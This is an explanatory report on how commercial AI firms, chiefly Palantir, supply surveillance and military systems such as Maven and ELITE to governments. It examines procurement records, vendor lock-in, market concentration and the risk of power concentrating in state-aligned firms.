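# AI for surveillance and defence, and the concentration of power in state-aligned firms

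## What these firms sell and what the dispute is about

Governments use artificial intelligence to watch people, sort the records they keep on them, and plan and fight wars. Private companies write most of the software, train the models and run the data centres, and a fairly small number of them now serve police forces, spy agencies and armies at once. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, attributed governments' reliance on these companies to how AI is funded. Federal funding drove earlier military technologies, but commercial firms pay for most AI and aim it at civilian customers, so a defence ministry that wants it has to persuade those firms to work with it.

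The dispute is about the consequences of that arrangement. Supporters of the arrangement argue that democracies need the best tools to deter their rivals, and that well-built software can restrain officials as well as equip them. Critics reply that the same tools could give a few people in a government or a company power that nobody else can check. The dispute reflects a larger disagreement over whether the world would be safer or more dangerous if one country pulled far ahead in AI.

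### The layers of the market

Surveillance and defence systems collect data through sensors such as cameras, number-plate readers, drones and satellites. Hikvision, a Chinese firm whose largest shareholder belongs to the state-owned electronics group CETC, is among the biggest makers of surveillance cameras. Flock Safety sells plate readers to American police. Biometric matching software identifies some of the people the sensors record. It converts a face into a long list of numbers, compares that list with those in a stored gallery, and returns every entry closer than a set threshold. A looser threshold catches more of the people an agency is looking for, but also more people who merely resemble them. IDEMIA of France and SenseTime of China sell such systems.

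A data integration platform joins records from separate databases so that a user can search all of them for one person, place or object. Palantir, an American company, is the best-known supplier. Defence, intelligence and law enforcement agencies use its Gotham product to model and manage large bodies of data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Palantir files for IPO with manifesto against Silicon Valley surveillance* (2020). The French firm ChapsVision sells a rival product, and CETC built the platform that Chinese police use in Xinjiang. Palantir's customers generally pay it to join records they already hold, not to gather new data.

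Decision-support systems rank, flag or recommend, while a person keeps the formal decision. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite imagery, location data and other feeds on one map and automatically detects potential targets (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). It supports part of the targeting cycle, the military sequence of finding, identifying, approving, striking and assessing a target. The German company Helsing sells battlefield software to European forces.

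The newest layer consists of general-purpose models, which can summarise reports, answer questions in plain language and write code. The companies that train the most capable ones, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, are called frontier labs. Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China make competing models. All of these products need computing power, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle rent secure computing to American agencies. Huawei does similar business in China, as does OVHcloud in France.

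The layers depend on one another. Anthropic's Claude models reached users on classified networks largely through Palantir's Maven platform, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. Shannon Clark, Palantir's head of defence growth, told reporters in 2024 that the company wanted to be able to connect any new sensor or AI tool the government bought, as Albon reported. This is convenient for the buyer, but because other products connect through the integration platform, it is probably the hardest layer to replace. Depending on a supplier because leaving would be costly, slow or disruptive is usually called lock-in.

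### One record on its way through a platform

Nora Hughes, an invented person, was born on 4 March 1988. A licensing agency lists her name, date of birth, car and an address on Elm Street. A clinic's billing database lists an N. Hughes with the same date of birth, on Mill Road. The police store every number plate that passes a roadside camera, and a court's list of people who missed a hearing includes Nora's name. Until now nobody could search all four sets of records together, because each office laid out its tables differently and had its own rules about who could see them.

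Engineers begin by mapping every database onto one scheme of people, vehicles, addresses and events. They then work out which records belong to the same person, for example whether a licence holder and a clinic's patient are the same woman. The classic method, published by the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter in 1969, compares records field by field and weights each agreement by how much more often it occurs between two records of one person than between records of two strangers. In a made-up example, two records have the same surname and date of birth but different addresses. If surnames agree in 90% of true pairs (two records of the same person) and in 1 in 1,000 pairs of strangers, the agreement multiplies the odds of a true match by 900. If dates of birth agree in 95% of true pairs and 1 in 20,000 pairs of strangers, that agreement multiplies the odds by 19,000. If addresses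 differ in 40% of true pairs, since people move, and in nearly all pairs of strangers, the difference multiplies the odds by about 0.4.

If a register of a million people includes the patient, the odds that a given entry is hers are about one to a million before any comparison. Multiplying everything out gives odds of 6.8 to 1, or a probability of 87%, that the entry is hers. On that evidence, about one merge in eight would join two different women. Commercial products may use trained models instead of fixed weights, but they also have to turn partial agreement into a yes or a no.

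Suppose the customer has set its threshold low enough for the merge to go through. An investigator who types Nora's name gets a single page with her photograph, her car, both addresses and a map of where cameras recorded the plate. The page looks just as reliable if the merge was wrong. The platform then scores the addresses. It gives Mill Road 80 out of 100 because that address is newer and a camera nearby recorded her car twice. Because Nora is on the court's list, the new address also sets off an alert.

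An officer reads the alert and drives to Mill Road. The decision was formally hers throughout, and she could have checked where the address came from or waited for a second source, but the software didn't require her to do either. If the match was false, the person who opens the door is a stranger with Nora's surname and birthday.

In January 2026 the news site 404 Media reported on a real tool that comes close to this: ELITE, which Palantir was developing for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). According to Banner and Backbone's newsletter *Karp Sells Palantir as a Rights Guardian. Here's What It Runs*, which relays 404 Media's reporting, ELITE fills a map with potential deportation targets, opens a dossier on each and attaches a confidence score to the person's current address. Some of the addresses reportedly come from the federal health department, whose programmes include Medicaid.

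In his February 2026 letter to shareholders, which Banner and Backbone quoted, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, argued that such a platform can limit which records each official may open and log what officials do, and that these controls are the best available guard against intrusion by the state. He has a point, since paper files don't record who has read them. But the customer sets the permissions, and a log restrains officials only if someone with authority over them reads it.

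### How the firms came to defence work

Karp, the investor Peter Thiel and several others founded Palantir in 2003. They planned to hunt terrorists with methods like those that PayPal, which Thiel had co-founded, used against fraud. IEEE Spectrum's *Leak Reminds Us to Watch Palantir Because It Could Be Watching Us* notes that the CIA was an early investor and customer, though it dates the founding to 2004. The CIA invested about $2 million through In-Q-Tel, a venture firm that US intelligence agencies fund. At Davos in 2023, Karp called the investment "really small", said that pilot projects came with it, and gave the real credit to a classified Defense Department unit that was struggling to find where terrorists planted improvised bombs, according to Banner and Backbone's *Follow the Money*.

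Project Maven, now the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, began with the narrow task of detecting and classifying objects in drone video, at first for the campaign against Islamic State. Drones were sending back more video than analysts could watch. Bob Work, then deputy defence secretary, created the project on 26 April 2017 with a two-page memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He told the team to label data, buy or build algorithms and, in 90-day sprints, fit them into programs of record, meaning military programmes with their own continuing line in the defence budget. The Department of Defense said that year that the immediate focus was 38 classes of object.

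Google signed on in September 2017. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that about 4,000 of its employees signed a letter of protest the following April. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that dozens resigned, though other reports put the number at about a dozen. In June, Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018), which cited people familiar with the meeting. Within a week, Google published principles ruling out many kinds of weapons and surveillance work.

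Maven continued without Google, and Palantir later built the Maven Smart System for it. In February 2025, Google removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its principles, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported. That July, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google and xAI awards matching one OpenAI had won a month earlier, according to Breaking Defense (2025). In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put their systems on classified networks.

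Anthropic was missing from that list. It had refused to let the military use Claude without restriction for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had responded in March by designating the company a supply chain risk, a legal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security. No American firm had received this designation before. Eight years after the Google protest, the most visible refusal had come from a company's leadership, and this time the government punished the company. At the end of August, the rival products Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on the Pentagon's general AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

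### State-aligned firms, and three worries about them

A state-aligned firm is a private company whose revenue, access or stated mission ties it closely to one government's security aims, whether by choice or under pressure. Palantir fits by its own description. In the 2020 filing that preceded its stock-market listing, its executives wrote "We have chosen sides" and named a goal of becoming the US government's default operating system, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Palantir waves the flag and embraces its U.S. government roots* (2020). Its revenue now ties it to the government a little less closely. In the third quarter of 2026 the US government paid the company $953 million, about 41% of its total revenue, and American businesses paid slightly more than the government for the first time, according to Palantir (2026). Pressure matters more in other cases. Chinese law requires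 companies to assist state intelligence work, and in the Anthropic episode the US government tried to get its way by threatening the firm's business. Anthropic still refused despite its close ties to the government, so such ties do not guarantee obedience.

People who object to these firms often run together three different fears, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

The state may gain too much power through the firm. Many limits on government have come from the time and effort its work requires. An agency could in principle have assembled Nora's file by hand, but it would have taken weeks, so officials did it only for serious suspects. Software removes this practical limit without any change in the law. A lawful-use clause is a contract term that lets the government use a model for any purpose it considers lawful. It removes another obstacle, because the officials who want to use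 the tool also make the first judgement of what the law allows. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded terms of this kind from Anthropic.

Or the firm may gain power over the state. Layish, writing for the campaign group Electronic Frontiers Australia, cited analysts in Britain's National Health Service who warned that much of their work on its data platform would be lost if the service lost access to Palantir's software. This is good evidence of dependence, but weaker evidence that Palantir has used that dependence to get its way on policy, for which Layish offered no clear case. Buyers can also protect themselves. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it would have been irresponsible to rely on a single AI company, and that officials sought out several once one partner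 proved unwilling. That works well enough for models, which have substitutes, but moving a decade of joined-up records off an integration platform would be much harder. And if a government frees itself from every supplier able to refuse it, it reduces the risk described here but increases the previous one.

The last fear is that a small group inside the government or the company takes control of both. Legislators, judges, board members and ordinary staff can all obstruct a bad order, and Google's employees obstructed one they thought bad in 2018. Concentration of power here means that few people can make and enforce major decisions, and others can no longer check or remove them. A handful of officials and executives who controlled the software, and needed few other people to run it, would have gone some way towards that.

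It can be hard to tell which of these is happening. In November 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's satellite internet service, had again stopped working on Ukrainian drones flying faster than 161 kilometres an hour. SpaceX denied any change. According to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*, which drew on reporting by Ars Technica, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the US government owns and controls the system, President Trump denied making the decision, and the Pentagon's inspector general declined to investigate. The cause may have been only a technical fault. If someone did make a decision, outsiders cannot tell whether it was a company or a government.

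### Where catastrophe comes in

Catastrophic risk here means the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, or of an oppressive order that cannot be undone. A wrongful arrest is far below that scale, and most of what these companies sell will never cause harm on it. Used widely, though, the tools might contribute to such harm. Repression has always needed many people willing to inform, to follow others and to make arrests. Software that finds an opposition's organisers reduces the number of people needed, and it can be used again against whoever tries to organise next. Military AI adds another danger, because faster targeting leaves less time to notice a mistake or to negotiate before two armed states escalate.

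Karp answers that his company's products deter war. In a passage that Banner and Backbone quoted, he told investors in November 2026 that "our products are built to avoid war," because an adversary who expects enough pain will not start one. The Pentagon makes a similar argument about the country as a whole. Noury reported that it called American leadership in AI "indispensable to national security" when it announced the May agreements. Taken far enough, this argument supports national dominance, a lead in AI large enough for one country to impose terms that its rivals cannot resist. Such a lead might end a dangerous race, but it might also provoke a rival to strike before it is complete, or leave nobody strong enough to oppose whoever controls the leading country.

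### What each kind of evidence can answer

Contracts and procurement records are good evidence of who bought what and on which terms, but they can be hard to obtain. The Intercept had to sue for the records used in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). Contracts also show little about whether a product works or how people use it. Accounts of systems in use, such as the court testimony by immigration agents behind part of the ELITE story, provide more of that information. But they tend to surface when something has gone wrong or somebody has leaked, so they are a poor guide to how often things go wrong.

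In experiments, researchers can count a face matcher's errors or test how readily people accept a bad recommendation, but the setting is calmer than a raid or a war. With statistical studies, they can compare many cities or countries and test whether surveillance AI is associated with fewer protests. It is difficult to establish cause this way, because governments that fear protest also buy more cameras.

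The lawsuits between Anthropic and the government put both sides' positions on record and test how far a state may push a supplier, but they concern one unusual company. Statutes show what officials may do. Audits show whether anyone checked, though an inspector can decline to do so, as the Starshield case shows. There are no cases yet involving AI in which someone seized power or a country gained a decisive lead, so arguments about these outcomes rest on theory. Readers can examine the theory's steps and assumptions, but it has no track record to check.

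Opinion surveys are useful mainly for learning what people expect and would accept. Bowne surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at commercial AI firms and found that they regarded the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its procurement rules. His results cannot show how they would respond to a demand they thought wrong.

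## What contracts and procurement records show

Governments usually come to depend on a software supplier gradually. An agency tries a product on a small scale, buys more from the same company without competitive bidding, combines its purchases under one agreement, and eventually gives the product its own budget line. Officials usually have a sensible reason for each step. Contracts and award notices are the best evidence of this process because they give dates, sums and the method of award, but the largest sums they list often haven't been spent.

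### Ceilings and money

A contract ceiling is the most an agency may spend under a contract. An obligation is a legal commitment to pay for a particular order, and payment follows as the supplier delivers. In March 2026 the Army signed a ten-year agreement with a ceiling of $20 billion with Anduril, an American maker of drones and military software. Anduril's president, Matthew Steckman, said, "There's no money attached to it, this is just a contract vehicle," according to Observer's *Alex Karp, Palmer Luckey and the Pentagon’s New Defense-Tech Order* (2026).

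Palantir's large military contracts also have ceilings far above the amounts committed. The Army can spend up to $10 billion under its agreement with the company. Federal Compass' *Consolidated Enterprise Agreement for Palantir USG Inc's Commercial Solutions*, a commercial database entry that lists orders up to the end of December 2025, shows obligations of $414.1 million, or 4% of the ceiling. The main contract for the Maven Smart System has a ceiling of $1.275 billion. HigherGov's *W911QX24D0012*, a similar entry last modified in September 2025, shows obligations of $292.7 million, or 23% of the ceiling.

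Such databases are not exact. For a December 2025 order for the Army's Vantage data platform, HigherGov's *W519TC25D0039-W519TC26F0012* lists $68.9 million in obligations, while Federal Compass lists $21.2 million. But even if the Army had obligated three times what Federal Compass lists, nearly nine-tenths of the ceiling would remain unobligated.

Ceilings can also overlap. Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Extends Army Vantage Deal With $618.9 Million Contract* (2024) reported that Vantage got its own contract in December 2024, with a ceiling of $618.9 million. A year later the Army was ordering Vantage under the $10 billion agreement, so anyone who adds the two ceilings counts Vantage twice.

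These two contracts are only part of the relationship. Observer reports that Palantir's US government revenue was $809 million in the second quarter of 2026 alone. That is more than the two databases list for both contracts together, so much of its government income probably comes from elsewhere, including civilian agencies and perhaps classified work.

### Maven from prototype to budget line

Palantir's Maven work went into production after an agreement known as an "other transaction", which lets the Pentagon test a prototype without following most procurement rules. US law allows an agency to move from a successful prototype to production without another competition, provided it held one at the start. In May 2024 the Army's contracting command gave Palantir a five-year, sole-source production contract, meaning one awarded without competition, with a ceiling of $480 million. Officials solicited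 one bid and received one, according to the Pentagon's announcement, which HigherGov reproduces. The first order was for $153 million (Chowdhry, 2024, *Palantir Wins $480 Million Army Contract For Maven AI Technology*).

A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract by $795 million. DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025) reported that officials expected demand to grow over the next four years. The department had chosen its supplier before deciding how much to buy. An Army official told the outlet, "No acquisition decisions have been made", and said that having the contract ready would shorten the wait for licences.

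The number of Maven users then grew quickly. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in May 2025 that Maven had more than 20,000 active users, more than double the number in January. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, had told a House committee in 2024 that it had "tens of thousands" of users. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless Sankar was counting people who had accounts but seldom used them. A Pentagon official later told a conference that Maven had about 50,000 users by January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

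All these people have learned to use one company's software. The version used by Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Replacing the software would mean connecting all of those sources again.

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg told the department to make Maven a program of record by the end of September. He moved oversight to the Pentagon's digital and AI office and put the Army in charge of future contracts with Palantir, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. As a program of record, Maven would have its own budget line, so its survival would no longer depend on officials finding money for it in other accounts. Programs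 with their own line tend to continue until somebody argues for a cut.

The change may have taken longer than Feinberg wanted. Eight days before the deadline, Harper still described it only as something he had directed. Congress also has to supply the money. The Pentagon asked for $2.3 billion in fiscal 2027 for Maven and its companion system, the Joint Fires Network, according to CSIS. Banner and Backbone reported that the government was still running on a stopgap funding bill in November, and that a former congressional investigator expected the incoming Democratic majority to look into no-bid contracts.

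### One agreement for the whole Army

On 31 July 2025, the Army signed an enterprise agreement with Palantir. The agreement fixes prices and terms for the whole Army, whose offices then place orders as they need them. It merged 75 contracts: 15 that Palantir held directly and 60 related ones. It runs for up to ten years, and other Defense Department agencies can order from it too. U.S. Army (2025) described the $10 billion cap as a maximum and "not any specific obligations or commitments."

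The Army has a reasonable case for buying this way. It gets volume discounts, no longer pays resellers' fees, and avoids negotiating the same terms for the same product dozens of times. By March 2026 it had replaced 118 contracts with 14 such agreements, which by its own forecast could save up to $5.3 billion over their lifetime (Lynch, 2026, *Smarter Acquisition*).

It is less clear how much competition remains. Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (2025) noted that the Army received one bid for the Palantir agreement, and that four months earlier it had cancelled a planned $10 billion software purchase that would have been among its largest. Lynch wrote that orders beyond the contracts originally merged are still subject to competition. But according to HigherGov's *W519TC25D0039-N0018926FZ079*, the Navy held no competition when it used the agreement to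 order Palantir licences, on the ground that only one company could supply them. That justification is close to true by definition, because an office that asks for a product by name has usually already chosen the supplier.

### Awards without competition in 2026

In a one-page memo dated 4 August 2026 and titled "Funding Palantir", Feinberg told two senior officials to fund up to $243.9 million of the company's services through March 2027, and to look for further money through the end of 2028. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* (2026), he wrote that Palantir was helping the department understand delays in making and maintaining munitions, but did not say which products he wanted or which accounts should pay for them. Wakeman (2026) pointed out in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* that Feinberg also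 did not give the justification the law requires for work awarded without competition.

American law requires competition for government contracts by default. It allows exceptions, for instance when a need is urgent or only one company can do the work, but a contracting officer has to justify each one in writing. Greg Williams of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that one could read the Pentagon's memo on Palantir as a request for ideas, according to The Next Web's *A Pentagon memo tells staff to spend $244m with Palantir*. His caution is fair, since the memo tells staff to find money but does not yet award a contract. The Pentagon called the memo standard practice and said it sent similar ones about many companies, but it gave DefenseScoop no examples.

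Palantir has received $3.2 billion in federal obligations since 2024, about half of it through contracts for which nobody else bid, according to figures that The Next Web relayed. Across the federal government, the non-competitive share of awards rose from 12.6% in the first half of 2025 to 14.8% a year later. If those percentages count awards rather than dollars, they are a poor comparison for Palantir's share, which is measured in dollars.

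The immigration agency ICE had planned a competition for a five-year contract, worth $5 million to $10 million, to support the system that tracks visa screening. In October 2026 it cancelled the competition and decided to move the system onto Foundry, another Palantir platform. According to *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition* (Tang, 2026), which drew on reporting by Biometric Update, the five-page justification contained no price, schedule or assessment of why ICE had chosen Palantir. ICE left the existing contractor $1.65 million to keep the old system running for up to two years.

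ICE had tried to avoid this kind of dependence. Its investigators spent more than $150 million on their own analytics platform, RAVEn, but in August inspectors found that agents in six of the eleven field offices examined had largely stopped using it. Tang thinks moving to a platform that works is a sound engineering decision after that failure. But he notes that the visa-screening applications, which used to send data to a Palantir-built system, will now run inside one. If ICE later leaves the platform, it will have to rebuild the applications as well as move the records.

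### Lobbying, hiring and shareholdings

Palantir has hired people from the White House, the Defense Department, the CIA and Congress, according to *Inside Palantir's Expanding Influence Operation* (2025), an investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog critical of large technology companies. Mike Gallagher, a former Republican congressman, ran its defence business. In the other direction, President Trump made Gregory Barbaccia, a former Palantir head of intelligence, the federal government's chief information officer, and nominated Jacob Helberg, an adviser to Karp, to the State Department's top economic post. Palantir also spent more on lobbying in one quarter than Northrop Grumman, one of the largest American arms makers.

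At least 100 members of the administration had invested in Palantir, and Trump disclosed a holding of at least $1 million, according to ProPublica data cited by The Next Web. Feinberg's disclosures list no Palantir shares. According to Banner and Backbone, Palantir gave $10 million towards the new White House ballroom, but Mother Jones found no evidence that any donor received a contract in explicit exchange, and Palantir denied discussing gifts in return for contracts.

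None of this proves that influence decided an award. Companies that sell military software have good reason to hire people who have run military software projects, and some movement of staff is likely in any industry with a single dominant customer. The more plausible worry is that officials write requirements that fit a product they know well, or avoid pressing a supplier they hope to work for, and contract files would not record either.

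Two sources told DefenseScoop that Business Operators for National Defense, a programme that places private-sector executives inside military procurement, influenced the August memo. Their account relates more directly to a purchase than lobbying totals do, but DefenseScoop did not identify any Palantir executive among the participants.

In 2021 Louis Mosley, who leads Palantir's British business, argued in an email headed "Buying our way in…!" that buying existing suppliers to the National Health Service could overcome political resistance. Palantir later called the language regrettable, according to europeanpowell, a newsletter critical of the company that cited Bloomberg for the email.

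### The case for a single platform

The suppliers' first argument is speed. According to CSIS, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that the work officers now do in Maven used to take eight or nine systems, and people had to move information between them by hand. When a contract is already in place, a new unit can also get licences without waiting for a tender.

Interoperability is probably a stronger reason, because armies that fight together need to see the same map. Palantir presented a further Maven contract, worth up to $99.8 million, as a way to connect headquarters with units in the field, according to Intelligence Community News' *Palantir expands Maven Smart System*. The UK Ministry of Defence gave a similar reason in an official notice, *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2025), which describes the ministry's software as "interoperable with NATO and other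 allied nations Palantir systems." Interoperability is a real benefit, but each ally that buys the platform makes it harder for the others to leave.

Customers often add that no rival is as good as Palantir. RAVEn's failure supports them, at least on whether an agency should build its own software. But a buyer who never holds a competition cannot know whether another company has caught up, and competition need not be slow. In September 2026 the Army finished a three-phase contest, which took six weeks, to replace nine old ammunition-management systems. Palantir won the $48.1 million award, according to Observer, so it can evidently win contracts through competition too.

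The Army has also tried splitting a system among suppliers. In June 2026 it chose Anduril to lead the common data layer of its new command system, and in October it gave the company a contract worth up to $1.8 billion, including $162.8 million for the initial period. At least nine other companies supply applications, and Palantir provides some of the underlying software, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anduril wins up to $1.8B Army deal to bring NGC2 to I Corps*. Splitting the work makes any one application easier to replace. The data layer could still prove hard to replace, in which case the Army will have exchanged some dependence on Palantir for dependence on Anduril.

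### Measuring concentration, and what the measure leaves out

Economists commonly measure how far a few firms dominate a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each firm's percentage share of sales and add up the results. Suppose that four companies sell data integration platforms to governments, with invented shares of 50, 20, 15 and 15 percent:

50² + 20² + 15² + 15² = 2,500 + 400 + 225 + 225 = 3,350

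A monopoly would score 10,000. Under the 2023 US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800, and this one scores 3,350. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it, which is almost exactly three. If the two smallest firms merged, the score would rise by 450, to 3,800.

Measures of concentration depend heavily on how the market is defined. Palantir won 40% of the unclassified money that the Pentagon committed in fiscal 2025 through "commercial solutions openings", a simplified way of buying new technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026). The company's share was $27 million, which implies a total of about $68 million, too small a market to show much about Palantir's position in the Pentagon as a whole.

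The index has a more serious weakness here because it contains only sales, while lock-in depends on the cost of leaving. For example, a police force might pay its supplier €10 million a year when a rival offers an equally good service for €7 million. Switching would involve a one-off cost of €12 million to transfer and check the records, run both systems side by side for a while and retrain the staff. Over three years the force would save only €9 million in fees, so it stays. The supplier could even raise its price to just under €11 million a year before switching became worthwhile over that period. Over seven years, at the original price, the force would save €21 million in fees, which is more than the cost of switching, so it should switch.

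In this example, the index would be 3,350 whether leaving cost €12 million or nothing, because the cost of leaving doesn't affect any company's market share. An existing customer can find it very hard to switch suppliers even in a market where a new customer could choose freely. According to europeanpowell, which relayed an account of Financial Times reporting, Britain's state-owned electricity grid operator awarded Palantir £21.2 million without a competition in August 2026, after concluding that its critical processes relied too heavily on the company to hold one.

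Even AI models take work to replace. According to CSIS, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not simply turn on other models in its classified systems.

### Who has left and who has renewed

North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, is the clearest example of a large customer leaving Palantir. It chose the company's Gotham software for its police in 2019 and plans to replace it with software from the German company Celonis by the end of 2027, according to the Polish news site Eska. The state's interior minister, Herbert Reul, had previously defended Palantir because he saw no alternative. European products have since improved, and Celonis was considerably cheaper. The Celonis contract runs for up to seven years, long enough for savings to cover the cost of a move. The Greens, who share power in the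 state, also wanted less dependence on American suppliers, and critics of Gotham worried that US law could compel Palantir to hand over data. The state still has to make the switch, which is the harder part.

France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, is leaving Palantir for the French company ChapsVision. Banner and Backbone dated the announcement to June 2026. In Germany, Bavaria and Hesse still use Palantir and say they would replace it if European products proved themselves. Baden-Württemberg also wants a European tool, but it recently extended its Palantir contract to 2030, as Eska reported.

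Accounts differ on whether Britain is ending Palantir's health service contract early or has extended it. Palantir runs the Federated Data Platform, which links patient records across NHS hospitals in England, under a contract worth up to £330 million. On 16 November 2026 the health minister James Frith told Parliament that the contract would end in March 2029 and that the government would begin buying a replacement. Eska described this as an early end, but according to europeanpowell, the government had extended the contract by two years and declined to use a break clause that would have let it leave in 2027.

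The government's reason was continuity of care, a serious concern when hospitals rely on a system. But Foxglove, a legal campaign group, says the contract already obliges Palantir to give up to 24 months of support after termination. If that is right, ministers could have ended the contract in 2027 and still had the company's help until 2029. They have not said whether Palantir may bid for the replacement. Banner and Backbone reported that some hospitals say they do not use the platform at all, so it should be easier to replace there.

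The British defence ministry renewed its agreement with Palantir with less public argument. In December 2025 it decided on a direct award worth £240.6 million, covering April 2026 to March 2029, according to its notice. The new agreement is worth more than three times as much as the previous one, europeanpowell reports.

Smaller British customers have found it easier to leave Palantir. The housing ministry replaced the company and says doing so saved millions of pounds, and five police forces in the East Midlands ended a trial. In May 2026 the Mayor of London blocked a £50 million deal between Palantir and the Metropolitan Police over failings in how the force had handled the procurement. Palantir sued, the parties settled, and the police will now hold an open tender in which the company can compete.

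Poland, by contrast, agreed on 27 November 2026 to buy the Maven Smart System for about $300 million over five years. According to Banner and Backbone, which relayed reports from Bloomberg and other outlets, Defence Minister Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz said that no European company could offer the same capabilities and that Maven would bring Poland closer to NATO.

These cases suggest that a customer's decision to switch suppliers depends more on having a usable alternative than on disliking the current supplier. German critics had objected to Gotham for years, but Reul changed course when he had something else to buy. Switching is also easier if the customer is still running a trial, or uses the product for one purpose and does not share it with allies. Maven meets neither condition, and Poland's minister saw no equal to it.

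### What buyers can inspect

Kosiniak-Kamysz promised that Poland's military would keep control of the servers and the data, with "all the keys in our hands." Nobody had independently checked the claim when Banner and Backbone reported it. Poland's ombudsman had asked the defence ministry how it assessed the privacy risks of working with Palantir, but the newsletter found no public answer.

A customer that controls the servers can see who logs in, restrict what leaves its network and keep its records if the supplier withdraws. According to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*, the US Marine Corps extended Maven accounts to all its echelons in October 2026 and describes the platform as government-owned and contractor-operated, with data and interfaces that belong to the Defense Department. Owning the interfaces should make it cheaper to connect a rival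 supplier's product later.

Customers of commercial software do not normally receive its source code, and they depend on the supplier for updates. Palantir says, according to Eska, that neither it nor anyone else can open customers' data without authorisation or cut off their access to the software. A customer could test the claim about data by monitoring its own network, but it would have more trouble confirming that no future update could disable the software or change how it ranks a target.

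Outsiders can learn even less from public notices. Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site, lists performance measures for one government contract with Palantir. They include whether the company meets each programme's requirements on time and keeps its promises on matters such as skills and jobs. A supplier could do well on both measures even if its software often linked records belonging to different people. Prices can be equally hard to find. The Pentagon, the Marine Corps and Palantir did not immediately answer DefenseScoop's questions about what the new Maven accounts cost.

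## Surveillance systems observed in use

Outsiders usually learn what officers see on their phones, and how they respond to it, from leaked manuals, testimony ordered by a judge or apps obtained by researchers. London's police are unusual in publishing their own counts.

### ImmigrationOS and ELITE in the United States

In April 2025 ICE gave Palantir a contract worth almost $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, according to TechRadar's *Palantir to develop “ImmigrationOS” for ICE to speed up deportations*. The platform is meant to manage deportations from the selection of targets to their departure. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) reports that ICE awarded the contract without competition, saying the work was urgent and only Palantir could deliver it.

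ICE can draw on state driving records, Social Security data, jail and court systems, and commercial files on people's utilities, phones and finances. According to Jacobs in *The US just got an AI layer for immigration*, ImmigrationOS works out which of these records belong to the same person and ranks leads for officers.

ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement) is the tool officers carry in the field. It is unclear which contract paid for it. Procurement records link its name to a $29.9 million Palantir agreement, according to *Guide and Deposition Link ICE Raids to ELITE Targeting App*, an automated news summary from Particle.news. But Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues consider ELITE's link to ImmigrationOS unresolved. If ICE added a new targeting tool to an existing contract, it may have had no lawful reason to skip a competition for that tool.

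404 Media's *‘ELITE’* drew on internal ICE material, procurement records and an official's sworn testimony. The outlet later published a version of ELITE's manual in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*. Officers can filter ELITE's map of targets by categories such as criminality or location, and each dossier includes a photograph and an immigration file number. According to Joseph Cox (2026), who wrote the original report, each address has a confidence score from 0 to 100 based on its source and age, and his examples include scores of 98.95 and 77.25. The sources include the federal health department, the agency that handles visas and citizenship, and a commercial database called CLEAR.

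ELITE reports its address scores to two decimal places, but nobody outside the agency can check whether they are that precise. A score of 77.25 would be well calibrated if about 77 of every 100 addresses that received it were correct. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues found no public information on ELITE's accuracy.

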